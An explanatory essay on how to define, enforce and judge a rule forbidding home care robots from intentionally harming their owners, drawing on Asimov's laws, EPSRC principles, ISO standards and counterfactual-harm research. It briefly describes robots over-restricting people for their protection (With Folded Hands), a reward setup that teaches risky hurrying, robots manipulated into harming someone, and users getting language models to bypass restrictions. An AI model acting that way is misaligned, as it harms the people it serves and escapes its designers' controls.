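# Forbidding Robots from Intentionally Harming Their Owners: How to Define, Enforce and Judge the Rule

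## What the rule says and where it comes from

Under the proposed rule, a robot that works among people must not intentionally harm its owner and must shut down if it does. The manufacturer would build the rule into the software that chooses the robot's actions, in addition to the guards, speed limits and warnings that any appliance has. Its best-known precursor is the First Law of Robotics, from Isaac Asimov's science-fiction stories of the early 1940s. Roboticists, lawyers and philosophers have disagreed ever since about whether such a rule can work. Some think rules should instead apply to the people who make, sell and use robots, because only they can be held responsible for what a robot does.

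Anyone applying the rule must first decide who the owner is, what counts as harm, what counts as intentional, and what follows a violation. For example, a daughter might buy her mother a robot with wheels and two arms to fetch and carry things, hand her hot drinks, and help her get out of her chair. The mother might live with her husband and have a cleaner who comes on Fridays. The care robots described in The Conversation's *Asimov’s laws of robotics aren’t the moral guidelines they appear to be* do similar work for older people, remind them about medication, and raise an alarm in some emergencies.

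"Owner" here means the person the rule protects, and whoever writes the rule has to say whether that is the buyer, the user or everyone in the home. For example, a daughter might buy a robot for her mother to use, but when the robot handles a hot kettle, the husband and the cleaner may be standing just as close to it as the mother.

Some injuries, such as a scald or a broken hip, are clearly harm. It is harder to say whether an insult counts, or a bruise on the forearm from the grip that kept the mother from falling. In *The Laws Of Robotics*, Bartneck (2021) asked Sean Welsh, a philosopher who studies robots, about harm. Welsh accepted that a robot could harm him by insulting him all day but thought this nowhere near as bad as a beating with a stick.

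The word "intentionally" distinguishes a robot that pours tea on the mother to make her move from one that spills it because a wheel catches on the rug. It applies less clearly to a robot that expects to splash her but carries on because the route is short. The rule also leaves open whether the robot's own software shuts it down, the daughter does so with a switch, or the manufacturer does so remotely. The timing of the shutdown matters too, because a robot that cuts its power while holding up half the mother's weight will drop her.

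### Asimov's First Law

Asimov came to the idea because he was tired of 1920s science fiction, in which robots regularly destroyed their creators. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993), which closely studies the stories as if they were design experiments, quotes him as wanting "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers" instead. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*, the First Law appeared on its own in "Liar!" in May 1941, and all three laws appeared together in "Runaround" in March 1942. Asimov credited the wording to his editor, John W. Campbell, and a conversation in December 1940, but Campbell thought the laws were already implicit in the stories.

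The First Law reads, "A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction ..." The Second Law requires a robot to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the others.

The First Law is much wider than the rule for the home robot. It protects every human being, not just the owner, and it covers harm that a robot merely allows. It also doesn't require intent or knowledge, so a robot that catches a wheel on the rug and scalds the mother has broken the law as worded.

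The First Law also includes no penalty. Asimov's robots have the laws built into their brains, so that, as Clarke put it, breaking them should never even enter a robot's mind. A designer who believed that would see no need for a shutdown clause. The closest thing to a penalty appears in some of the stories, where a robot that discovers it has unknowingly harmed someone suffers a mental collapse that can permanently ruin its brain. The rule for the home robot is based on the assumption that the safeguard may fail and that someone should decide beforehand what happens if it does.

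In Asimov's first robot story, a robot hurts its owner. Robbie snatches Gloria, the little girl he belongs to, out of the path of a tractor, and because he does not slow down, he knocks the breath out of her. Clarke read this as a judgement that a moment's breathlessness was less harmful than being hit by the tractor. That is surely how a robot should behave, but the First Law as written does not rank harms. Clarke concluded that any useful robot would have to judge how far it could breach the laws while keeping the risk tolerable.

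### "To its knowledge"

Asimov himself found the larger gap, which is that the usual wording of the First Law leaves out what the robot knows. In his novel *The Naked Sun* (1957), the detective Elijah Baley investigates a murder on a planet where robots do nearly all the work. He complains that this wording misrepresents the law and corrects it to "A robot may do nothing that, to its knowledge, will harm a human being". He qualifies the second half in the same way, so that a robot must not knowingly allow a human being to come to harm.

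Baley needs the change because a robot can take part in a killing without knowing it. Bartneck took one such case from the novel. One robot puts poison on an arrow without knowing that it is poison. A second robot, also unaware of the poison, tells a boy that a certain man comes from Earth and hands him the arrow. Each robot's action is harmless as far as it can tell, and only the human who divided up the work knows that the two actions together will kill. Under the 1942 wording, both robots have arguably broken the law. But a rule inside a robot can't respond to facts the robot lacks, so no machine could always obey the law as worded.

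Baley's version depends on what the robot knows, not on what it intends. If somebody has swapped the sugar for a drug and the home robot unknowingly stirs it into the mother's tea, the robot breaks the First Law of 1942 but neither Baley's version nor a rule against intentional harm. If it rushes a full, hot cup past her hand because that is the quickest way to the table, knowing the tea will splash her, it breaks Baley's version. It breaks a rule against intentional harm only if that rule counts harm the robot foresees but doesn't aim at. If the robot throws the tea at her to keep her in her chair, it breaks all three rules.

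A rule that depends on what the robot knows is also easier to keep when the robot is poorly equipped. A robot with no temperature sensor, for example, never knows that the tea is scalding. Bartneck raised a harder version of this problem, which is that the robot may not know that it does not know. Welsh agreed that this was a big problem for robots outside the laboratory, and blamed the best-known crashes of self-driving vehicles on misclassification. A rule that includes "to its knowledge" or "intentionally" therefore needs a second rule, which only the manufacturer can keep, about what the robot must be able to detect.

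### Rules for the people behind the robot

In 2009 the engineers Robin Murphy and David Woods proposed replacing Asimov's laws. Murphy, who worked on rescue robots, wrote about the proposal in *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009), a post on the website of CRASAR, a centre for robot-assisted search and rescue. She thought the laws needed an answer because people were taking them seriously as a framework for human-robot interaction, while a rescue robot has to work with both its operators and the people it is sent to help. Woods complained in Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009) that "our cultural view of robots has always been anti-people, pro-robot".

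Their first law forbids people to deploy a robot unless the robot and the humans who work with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The second requires a robot to respond to people in ways that suit their roles. The third gives it enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can hand over control smoothly.

Murphy and Woods's technical reason was that robots could not reliably recognise a human being, read a person's intent or make sense of a scene, so a law that made the robot the guardian of everyone's safety required abilities it did not have. Their legal reason was that the law treats a robot as a product, and after an accident people look for whoever set it up wrongly or failed to stop it in time. Murphy and Woods wanted robots to carry recorders, like aircraft black boxes, so that investigators could reconstruct what the machine was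 doing. They were also scathing about designers who call an accident unpredictable, because a designer may not foresee the particular disturbance but can be sure that there will be some. The point about handing over control is probably the most useful for the home robot. Before the robot lets go of the mother, for whatever reason, somebody or something else must be holding her up.

A British group reached a similar position a year later. In September 2010 two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, brought together people from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences. The group put its principles online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017) published them formally in *Principles of robotics*. The group did not adopt Asimov's laws, mainly because they treat robots as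 if they were people, when the humans who design and use robots must be the subjects of any law. It also gave practical reasons, among them that no robot can know all the ways a human might come to harm.

The EPSRC principles are five:

1. Nobody should design a robot solely or primarily to kill or harm humans, except in the interests of national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are the responsible agents, and they should design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including privacy law.
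3. Robots are products, and their makers should use processes that assure safety and security.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's machine nature should be transparent.
5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

In its commentary on the fifth principle, the group thought cars were a better model for robots than pets were. Every car in Britain has a registered keeper, but nobody has to register as the owner of a dog or cat. If robots were registered like cars, someone injured by a robot would at least know whom to approach first, even if the designer and user turned out to share the fault. The group also declined to give manufacturers or owners a right to build "self-defence" into a robot.

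A robot harms its owner intentionally if its software selects an action because of the injury the action would cause. One can hope to find out whether this happened without supposing that the robot has feelings or should be put on trial. This definition reduces a difficulty raised by Boden and colleagues. The plain-language version of their fourth principle refers to "the illusion of emotions and intent", and if a robot's intent is only an illusion, a rule that forbids intentional harm forbids nothing. Under this definition, the rule requires manufacturers to build robots that do not select actions in order to harm their owners.

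The manufacturer also needs a requirement of this kind. A duty to make the robot safe does not specify which actions an engineer should exclude, and, as Welsh pointed out to Bartneck, nobody can program a robot for every situation in advance. A robot in a new situation has to choose for itself, so it needs a built-in way to distinguish acceptable choices from unacceptable ones.

### A rule in English

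Singer (2009), in *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, asked why no real robot followed the laws. Rodney Brooks of iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, answered that he could not build them in. The roboticist Daniel Wilson said the trouble with the laws was that "they are in English. How the heck do you program that?" Singer gave more weight to another objection, that the military was paying for robots whose purpose is to harm people, but this hardly applies to a robot that carries tea.

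Wilson's question was fair, because programs of that period acted on conditions an engineer had specified, such as a distance in centimetres or a force in newtons, and no sensor measures "harm". Researchers could make progress by defining the words more narrowly, as Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni had done in 1994 for a planning program, but the engineer was then enforcing the narrower definition instead of the original English sentence.

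Language models, which learn to interpret and produce language from very large amounts of text, have changed this. Some of them also take in images. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) quotes the 2009 objection and replies that rules in ordinary language can now steer a robot directly, through a "robot constitution" that the model receives along with its task. Such a model can connect a general rule with a particular scene, so nobody has to write code saying that a person with a nut allergy must not get peanuts.

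This answers Wilson, but Brooks's complaint still partly holds. A sentence given to a model influences what the robot does but doesn't guarantee it, and Sermanet and colleagues warn that these models produce false information and that users can get them to bypass their restrictions. The four decisions also remain. If the manufacturer writes only "do not intentionally harm the owner", the model will apply whatever sense of "harm" and "intentionally" it learned in training, and the manufacturer may not find out what that sense is until somebody gets hurt.

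### Terms for stating the rule exactly

Engineers and philosophers use a few technical terms to define those words precisely. A robot's *policy* maps what it observes to what it does. For example, a policy might determine how the robot moves its arm, given a camera image and the weight in its gripper. A programmer can write the policy, or the robot can learn it through training. Either way, a rule affects what the robot does only if it changes or overrides the policy.

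In one common kind of training, the robot receives a *reward*, a number that scores how well it has done, and the training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total. Suppose the home robot earns one extra point for each cup it delivers in a hurry and loses 100 points for a scald, and hurrying adds a 1-in-200 chance of a scald. Hurrying then gains one point per cup and loses half a point on average, so the robot will learn to hurry. A *constraint*, by contrast, is a limit that the policy must respect regardless of the reward for breaking it. If the designer allows hurrying to add no more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of a scald, the robot may not hurry, even for a million points.

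A *causal model* is a set of variables and equations from which one can work out what would change if an action changed. A very small one for the tea could have two equations:

- Spill = 1 if the robot moves fast with a full cup, or if somebody jolts its arm; otherwise 0.
- Scald = 1 if Spill = 1 and the tea is hot; otherwise 0.

Suppose the robot moved fast with a full cup of hot tea, nobody touched its arm, and the mother was scalded. To find out whether the speed caused the scald, an investigator changes "fast" to "slow", keeps the other conditions the same, and solves the equations again. Spill becomes 0, and so does Scald. The result is a *counterfactual*, a statement of what would have happened had the robot acted otherwise. If the cleaner had also jolted the arm, the calculation would give a scald at either speed, so hurrying would have made no difference. The equations do not yet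 show whether the robot scalded her intentionally, because they describe the effects of its action but not why the policy selected it.

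## Who the rule protects and whether it covers inaction

If the hot tea in that causal model lands on the cleaner instead of the mother, the equations give the same scald, but a rule that protects only the owner does not apply. Whoever writes the rule must also decide whether it covers inaction, such as the robot standing by while the mother slips.

### Owner, user or anyone nearby

A rule that protects only the owner is the simplest for the manufacturer. The robot has to learn about only one person, so an engineer can tune its grip and pace to her, and her safety always comes first. But if the rule defines the owner as the buyer, it can leave out the person the robot is meant to help. Fortune (2026) reported on Brenda Marquis of Durham, New Hampshire, who looks after her husband from a motorised wheelchair and began looking into robots because she could not find enough home care. If she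 bought one, the rule would not protect her husband.

The rule could protect every user instead of only the owner. Users have had a chance to read the instructions and agree to having the robot around, and a manufacturer can keep a list of them. But this rule would leave out people such as a cleaner or a visiting grandchild, who know the least about how the robot moves and never agreed to having it around.

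The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) wrote its safety standard to protect people in general. The published version (ISO, 2014) deals mainly with hazards to humans and extends, where appropriate, to pets and property. A draft revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (ISO, 2024), is limited "primarily to human safety" and places its requirements on the manufacturer and the supplier. A separate ISO working draft contrasts industrial workplaces, which restrict or exclude public access, with service robots, which may work around people of any age or ability.

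A robot that hands out tea can't be fenced off from people, so the ban on harm should probably cover everybody within its reach. This would make the robot slower, because it would have to give way to the cleaner as carefully as to the mother. It would also face more conflicts between people.

A robot can be required to protect everybody but take orders from only some people. ISO's draft has separate terms for the operator and the user, and a household can similarly keep one short list of people who may give the robot orders and another of people it should help first.

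### Three conflicts in the home

Suppose the mother loses her temper and orders the robot to hit the cleaner. A rule that protects only the owner doesn't forbid this, and neither does one that protects only users, unless the cleaner counts as a user. The manufacturer could also forbid the robot to obey unlawful orders, but that would protect the cleaner only indirectly, and the robot would have to know the law of assault.

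Clarke described a nastier version, in which a person threatens to kill himself unless the robot hurts somebody else. If that person is the robot's owner, and the rule protects only the owner and covers inaction, the robot may have to hurt the other person, because refusing would allow the owner to come to harm. If the rule forbids harming anybody and doesn't cover inaction, the robot can refuse.

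The robot's choice is harder when protecting the mother endangers the cleaner. Say the mother starts to fall while the cleaner is kneeling beside the chair, and the robot can reach the mother only by driving its base into the cleaner. Asimov's stories give no consistent answer. Clarke found one robot that would put the safety of the person it was talking to above anyone else's, and another that would not harm any human being, however wicked. He also found a later argument for going by the number of people saved, but that doesn't help when there is one person on each side.

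A human carer would probably apply different rules to helping and harming. If the mother and a neighbour both stumble, the carer may catch the mother first, because looking after her is the job, but may not push the neighbour to the floor to reach her. The same distinction would let the robot help its owner first while forbidding it to harm anyone. However, if the rule also covers injuries the robot foresees but does not intend, the robot may have to let the mother break a hip to avoid bruising the cleaner's shin.

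Two owners can also disagree. The mother tells the robot to help her up because she wants to walk in the garden, and her husband, who thinks the path is icy, tells it to keep her in her chair. The rule protects them both, but that does not settle whose order the robot should follow. In Asimov's later novels, two contradictory orders of about equal force could freeze a robot's mind, a condition called "roblock". More advanced robots avoided it by picking an option unpredictably and sticking to it. Neither response is suitable when the robot is already lifting the mother out of her chair.

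The household therefore needs to settle in advance who has authority, preferably subject by subject. The mother decides about her own walk, and paying for the robot does not give the daughter a vote. Either spouse can stop the robot, provided it stops by lowering the mother gently into the chair. Letting the robot decide who deserves obedience would be a mistake. Clarke described a story in which robots agree to obey whichever human being is fittest "by mind, character, and knowledge", and one of them eventually concludes that its fellow robot is a human being and fitter than the rest.

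### Recognising the protected person

A robot can obey the rule only if it can recognise the people the rule protects. In Asimov's 1985 novel *Robots and Empire*, one robot's makers define those people badly. Asimov Fandom wiki's summary of the novel says that visitors land on Solaria, a planet whose inhabitants have disappeared, and the robot overseer of an estate immediately attacks their captain. The wiki's entry on the overseer, *R. Landaree*, adds that it uses a whip and a blaster unhindered by the Laws of Robotics. Its makers had programmed it to recognise as human only people who spoke with a Solarian accent.

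The overseer accepts one visitor, Gladia, as human because she was born on Solaria and still has the accent. This doesn't protect her companions, because her orders cannot override the robot's instructions to destroy intruders. The novel shows the overseer using this definition, but it is unclear how many of the planet's other robots share it.

The overseer was dangerous even with the First Law in place, because it recognised human beings by their accent. Clarke pointed out that a designer could just as well define a human being by skin colour or height, and so change what the robot does without changing the law's wording. The captain in the novel realises that the robot might also attack a Solarian whose accent slipped. A home robot that recognised the mother only by her voice would have the same weakness, and she would lose the rule's protection if a stroke slurred her speech.

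Even a good system will sometimes fail to identify the mother. If the robot recognises her 99 times in 100 and hands her ten hot drinks a day, it will mistake her for somebody else about once every ten days. Under an owner-only rule, each mistake leaves her unprotected while a hot cup is moving towards her. A rule that protects everybody still covers her when the robot mistakes her for her sister, as long as it notices that someone is there.

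Detecting that someone is present is much easier. The simplest method is contact sensing, which ISO's draft defines as detection that requires touching the object, so the robot detects a person only when it touches her. The draft also defines equipment that senses a presence and signals the controls, which can stop the robot before it touches anyone. This equipment doesn't need to distinguish a person's leg from a chair leg, because stopping for either is safe.

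A robot that stops for everything cannot hand over a cup or help anyone stand. For those jobs it has to identify a person, and then a hand or a forearm, usually with cameras and a model trained on images. Such models have improved a lot since 2009, when Murphy and Woods wrote that robots could not reliably recognise a human being. They can still miss someone who is lying under a blanket or half hidden by a door, and a detector that works nearly all the time may not be reliable enough for a robot handling boiling water.

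The standards leave part of this problem to the manufacturer. ISO's draft refers to an older standard on how fast parts of the body approach a machine, but warns that the figures may not suit elderly people and children. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reported a broader criticism from Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher. The revision covers identifying hazards and assessing risks, but Lee objected that it offers no limits or testing methods suited to the complexities of people and home robots working together. If he is right, each manufacturer will have to decide how often a robot may miss the person it is helping.

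The robot should need much less evidence to protect someone than to accept their authority. It should treat anything that might be a person as a person, even if it sometimes mistakes a coat on a chair for one, and should check who is speaking before it obeys a risky order. Nobody, including the owner, should be able to persuade it not to protect someone. In another of Asimov's novels, *Lucky Starr and the Rings of Saturn*, a robot nearly kills a short man because its master, who comes from a uniformly tall people, has convinced it that the man isn't human.

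### "Little Lost Robot" and the inaction clause

According to The Daily Omnivore's *Three Laws of Robotics*, Asimov took the idea for the First Law's inaction clause from Arthur Hugh Clough's satirical poem "The Latest Decalogue". The poem follows the commandment against killing with the excuse that one "needst not strive / officiously to keep alive", and Asimov meant the clause to deny robots that excuse.

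In "Little Lost Robot", a story in *I, Robot*, Asimov (1950) also imagined removing the inaction clause. Researchers at a space base sometimes have to stand briefly in gamma radiation too weak to hurt them. Whenever they do, the nearest robot rushes in to drag them out, and if the field is a little stronger, it destroys the robot's brain on the way. The staff explain that a person can safely stay for half an hour, but the robots answer that he might forget and stay for an hour. Ordering the robots to keep away doesn't help, because obedience ranks below the First Law. The government therefore has a few robots secretly built with a shorter law: "No robot may harm a human being."

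Susan Calvin, the manufacturer's robot psychologist, is appalled and gives an example of what the shorter law permits. A robot could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing it was strong and fast enough to catch the weight before it hit him. Dropping it would not break the law, because the robot would expect no harm. But once the weight was falling, the robot could change its mind and let it hit the man, since only gravity would then be acting on him.

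Her colleague calls this far-fetched, but a robot that helps people stand could do much the same. It could lift the mother halfway out of her chair, then let go and allow her to fall, even though it was able to lift her the rest of the way.

Calvin's loophole depends on judging each moment separately, so that the release is innocent and the failure to catch is only an omission. A rule can close it without bringing back the whole inaction clause by requiring the robot to deal with any danger it has created and not to abandon anyone partway through a task in which they depend on it. Murphy and Woods's demand for a smooth handover of control supports a similar requirement.

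A programmer would need a provision like this anyway, because software has no natural line between acting and failing to act. A robot's control policy produces a command at every moment, and "stay still" is one of the possible commands. When the robot is supporting the mother's weight, "doing nothing" could mean holding its position, which takes power, or switching off its motors, which drops her, so the programmer has to specify which.

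The story also shows how hard it can be to find out which version of the First Law a robot has. An irritated researcher tells one of the modified robots to go and lose itself, and it hides among 62 others that look identical but have the full version. Calvin interviews all 63, and neither she nor the colleague who analyses the recordings can find any difference. An owner is unlikely to find out by talking to the robot, so the manufacturer should state plainly whether its rule covers inaction.

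Keeping the full clause is also dangerous because a robot that may not allow harm always has a reason to interfere, as the researchers found. Jack Williamson took this to its extreme in "With Folded Hands" (1947), in which robots assigned to guard people from harm forbid so much that people have nothing left to do. A clause that covers every human being also has no obvious limit. The philosopher James Moor imagined a robot roaming the world to prevent harm, which would take it away from the people it was meant to help at home. Any duty to rescue in the rule should cover only the people the robot is there to help and anyone it has put in danger.

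The shutdown penalty makes a broad inaction clause even more awkward. If the mother falls in the bathroom while the robot is charging in the kitchen, the robot has arguably allowed her to come to harm, and shutting it down would remove the only machine that could call for help. Elijah Baley's version, which forbids only *knowingly* allowing harm, resolves that case but not the one where the robot watches her get up alone and stays put because she told it to.

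### The owner's freedom to take risks

Tom Sorell, the philosopher who wrote the article in The Conversation, thought the robot should hold back, within limits. He accepted that Asimov's laws would suit a care robot meant mainly to keep an elderly person safe. But many care robots are supposed to help older people stay independent, and independent adults take risks. Falling is an everyday hazard after the age of 65, and Sorell thought a person could rationally prefer living with the after-effects of a fall to living under heavy monitoring. If an older person wants to take a steep walk and the robot defers to that choice, it breaks the First Law.

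Under Sorell's limits, the person must be a competent adult and any injury must be minor. Within those limits, he wanted both robots and family to respect her decision by neither stopping her nor telling anyone else what she was doing.

A defender of the duty of care, the obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable injuries, would reply that a robot cannot apply those limits. Nobody can tell before a fall whether the injury will be minor, because the same stumble can cause a bruise or a broken hip. Competence is also hard to judge. Momotaz Begum, a computer scientist whom Marquis contacted, according to Fortune, works on robots for people with Alzheimer's disease and other forms of dementia, who may understand a risk one day and not the next. And if a paid carer watched a frail client set off down an icy path and did nothing, the family would want an explanation, just as they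 would from whoever had replaced the carer with a robot.

It is not yet clear what the law should require of that robot. Loughborough University's *Clearer rules needed to keep home care robots safe, ethical and effective* describes a report urging the British government to introduce tailored rules for robots that care for people at home.

The two positions differ less than they seem to, because reasonable steps rarely require force. The robot can warn the mother about the ice, offer an arm, or walk beside her if she agrees. Sorell's argument counts against locking the door or holding her in her chair. Holding her there might well be a harm in itself, and the robot would be doing it intentionally, so a broad inaction clause could require what the ban on intentional harm forbids.

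They differ more over telling other people. If the robot reports every walk to the daughter, the mother gets the monitoring she wanted to avoid. But if the mother is lying on the path and doesn't answer, the robot no longer respects any choice she made by keeping quiet. She can settle most of this beforehand by choosing whom the robot should call and when.

For the home robot, the rule might then read:

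> Do not intentionally harm any person. Do not leave anyone in a danger you created, or partway through a task in which they depend on you. Warn your owner of other dangers and offer help, but do not restrain her while she can decide for herself.

The last few words matter a lot, and the robot is a poor judge of whether they apply. It should assume that an adult can decide for herself unless someone with the proper authority, after a real assessment, has told it otherwise. It also needs permission to act when there is no time to ask. If the mother is already falling, the robot should catch her, since choosing to walk doesn't mean she chose to fall. Its grip may bruise her forearm, and whether that bruise counts as harm depends on the default, which is the outcome we compare it with.

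## What counts as harm

A manufacturer deciding whether that bruise counts as harm would probably look first in the safety standards, where harm doesn't depend on what would have happened otherwise. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for the committees that write product standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A bruise is an injury, so by this definition the robot harmed the mother even if its grip saved her from a broken hip.

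The guide uses harm to define its other terms. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Engineers often multiply the two, so a 1-in-1,000 chance of a broken hip, with a severity score of 100, counts the same as a 1-in-10 chance of a bruise, with a severity score of 1. Safety is freedom from intolerable risk. What people will tolerate depends on factors including their society's values and the product's purpose.

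This works well for approving a product, because a committee can weigh the benefits of a standing aid when it decides how many bruises to tolerate, but it works less well for a rule with a penalty. The robot gripped the mother deliberately, so if it could predict the bruise, somebody could argue that it must now shut down for having caught her. Limits on force and pressure would make such bruises rarer, but they wouldn't settle whether the robot must shut down when one occurs.

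The definition is also too wide in one way and too narrow in others. It includes broken teacups, though the rule is about harm to people. It mostly excludes distress. The guide's 1999 wording, which Electropedia's *harm* (2013) preserves, began with "physical injury". The guide's 2014 edition dropped "physical", so serious damage to mental health can now qualify, but an afternoon of insults probably can't. The definition also covers only some losses of independence. If the mother's legs weaken because the robot fetches everything, that counts as damage to her health, but forgetting how to run her own kitchen doesn't.

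BS 8611, a guide to ethical harm from robots by the British standards body BSI (2023), covers psychological and social hazards as well as physical ones. BSI's *New robot standard addresses ethical hazards of automation*, which announced an earlier edition, gave over-dependence on robots and dehumanisation as examples. Designers should consider these hazards. But a robot may also distress the mother by beating her at cards, and it shouldn't shut down for that. The rule might count distress as harm only when a doctor would recognise it as damage to her health, and leave other distress to the robot's settings.

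### Comparing with what would have happened

The bruise seems acceptable because the mother would otherwise have hit the floor. Philosophers use the same reasoning in the *counterfactual comparative account*, which defines an action as harming a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) calls this the most widely accepted definition of harm and turns it into a formula that a machine can use.

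"Without it" needs some care, since a robot's policy always produces some command. Richens and colleagues therefore compare the robot's action with a default action, which whoever is asking about the harm has to name. For a medicine the default might be a placebo, and for a negligent doctor it might be the standard treatment. To find the expected harm of an action:

1. Choose the default action.
2. For each set of circumstances that might hold, such as the mother being dizzy or the rug being loose, use the causal model to work out how well off she would be after the robot's action and after the default.
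3. If she is worse off after the robot's action, record the difference. Otherwise record zero.
4. Average these numbers, giving each the weight of its probability.

In symbols, the expected harm is the average of max(0, U(default) − U(action)), where U, for utility, is a number for how well off the owner is. Without the zero, the times the robot helps her would cancel the times it hurts her.

### Two standing aids with the same fall rate

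Richens and colleagues illustrated the formula with two treatments for a disease that kills half of its untreated patients. The same numbers can describe two standing aids. Suppose the mother falls on half of her unaided attempts to get up. Aid A prevents 60% of those falls and has no other effect. Aid B keeps her up on 80% of attempts and pulls her over on the other 20%, whether or not she would have fallen without it.

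With aid A she falls on 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of attempts, and with aid B she also falls on 20%. Anyone who looks only at the fall rate will think the aids equally good. Out of 100 attempts, though, the falls come about differently:

| Without help | With the aid | Aid A | Aid B |
|---|---|---|---|
| She falls | She stays up | 30 | 40 |
| She falls | She falls | 20 | 10 |
| She stays up | She stays up | 50 | 40 |
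| She stays up | She falls | 0 | 10 |

If the default is no help, only the last row is harm. Staying up scores 1 and a fall scores 0, so the expected harm is 0 for aid A and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for aid B. The first row is benefit, which is 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, the same as each aid's improvement on no help. Richens and colleagues proved that the two are always equal, so a robot that only maximises the mother's average wellbeing will accept any amount of extra harm that brings an equal amount of extra benefit.

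They think doctors systematically prefer the treatment that never kills anyone who would have lived, and most families would surely choose aid A. To build that preference into a machine, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty from the utility:

V = U − λh

Here h is the harm and λ, the *harm aversion*, is a number the designer picks. Aid A scores 0.8 on average and aid B scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the robot chooses A for any λ above zero. The robot can still accept some harm. If the manufacturer improves aid B until it pulls her over on only 10% of attempts, B scores 0.9 − 0.05λ, which beats A when λ is below 2. At λ = 2, the robot requires three units of extra benefit for every unit of extra harm.

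Harm aversion may sacrifice fairly little benefit. Richens and colleagues tested it on a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, which other researchers had fitted to clinical trials. Compared with the dose that relieved symptoms most, a lower dose reduced the improvement by 2% and the expected harm by 90%. Nobody has shown that standing aids offer a similar trade-off, but looking for one is worthwhile for a manufacturer.

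Harm aversion also differs from ordinary caution. In another of the paper's examples, Alice has money in the stock market, and an AI assistant can scale her investment up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that adds $10 for certain. An assistant that penalises uncertainty never makes the trade, however cautious it is, and if it is cautious enough it cancels the investment, because it treats the market's ups and downs as if it had caused them. A harm-averse assistant never lowers her expected return. With enough harm aversion it makes the $10 trade, and with too little it multiplies her investment by twenty. A home robot that penalised every variation in the mother's wellbeing would have a similar reason to keep her in her chair.

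An extra penalty for falls with aid B would let the manufacturer avoid counterfactuals, but it could lead to harm if the aids change. Richens and colleagues prove that this risk applies to any objective that depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome. Under mild conditions, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes that would make the best policy by that objective needlessly harmful, even if the robot retrains. For example, a worn part might make aid A the one that pulls her over while a repair fixes aid B, and the extra penalty would then steer the robot towards the wrong aid. The theorem shows only that such a change exists, not how likely it is in an ordinary living room, so a fixed penalty might work for years.

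### What the fall rates leave open

The 0.1 for aid B depends on the assumption that the aid's failures are unrelated to whether the mother was about to fall. If aid B fails only when she is already toppling, it never causes a fall she would have avoided without it, and its expected harm is 0. If it fails only when she is steady, perhaps because it pulls against a confident movement, its expected harm is 0.2. All three cases give the same fall rates, so a trial that only counts falls can't tell them apart.

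Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a treatment on the same occasion, so even a perfect trial can only put bounds on counterfactual harm, and narrowing those bounds requires untestable assumptions. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, made this a main objection to the counterfactual approach.

Their other objection is that choosing the less harmful option each time can lead in a circle. They invented three ways of handling latent tuberculosis:

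- Without treatment, one patient in six dies within a year and the rest stay as they are.
- Strong antibiotics cure half the patients, with side effects, and leave the other half with an extensively drug-resistant infection.
- Weak antibiotics cure one in six without side effects and leave the rest with a less resistant infection, which is still worse than the latent one.

Strong antibiotics leave at least half the patients better off than no treatment would, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones would. Yet weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds of the patients worse off than no treatment would. A robot manufacturer could get the same result by testing each software update only against the previous version. After two apparent improvements, the mother would have a robot that hurts her more often than the first one did.

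This is an objection to comparing options in pairs and counting how many people are worse off. It is a weaker objection to the formula from Richens and colleagues, which measures how much worse off each person is and can compare every option with one fixed default. Each option then gets a single number, so the ranking can't be circular. The manufacturer has to keep the same default from one update to the next.

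Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average wellbeing. On their definition, an option is harmful if it leaves people worse off on average than the existing one, which a trial can measure. The ranking still depends on how each outcome is scored, and they show that two reasonable-looking sets of scores rank the three treatments in opposite orders. Aids A and B also count as equally harmless when only averages are compared. That may be good enough for choosing between designs, but if the mother falls, her daughter will want to know whether the robot pulled her over. To answer her, the manufacturer needs a causal model, and force sensors in the aid would help narrow the range between 0 and 0.2.

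*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes two refinements that would help with a robot that acts many times a minute. It defines harm separately for each step, and it distinguishes the *harm rate*, the share of people whom an action leaves worse off than an alternative would, from the *harm value*, the expected size of the loss. An aid that often bruises people has a higher harm rate than one that very occasionally breaks a hip, but the second may have the higher harm value. Expected harm also depends on whose causal model is used to calculate it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines harm relative to an AI system's internal model, so a robot whose model wrongly treats the mother as steady can calculate an expected harm of zero while it pulls her over.

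### Causing a bad outcome

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, started from the fact that people speak of *causing* harm, and built their definition on a theory of causation. They give each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and set a *default utility*, a level of wellbeing with which to compare the result. In place of a default action, then, they have a default condition for the person. An action harms her if it meets two conditions:

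1. The outcome scores below the default utility.
2. There is an alternative action such that taking this action *rather than* the alternative caused this outcome *rather than* a better one.

The "rather than" makes the causation contrastive, meaning that something is a cause only in comparison with something else. What Beckers and colleagues call *strict* harm has a third condition, that the alternative would not in fact have turned out worse.

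An action can meet either the second or the third condition without meeting the other because of how the theory tests for causes. An investigator switches the action to the alternative and solves the equations again, as in the tea example, but may also hold other variables at the values they actually had. Most of the definition's successes and failures come from holding variables fixed in this way.

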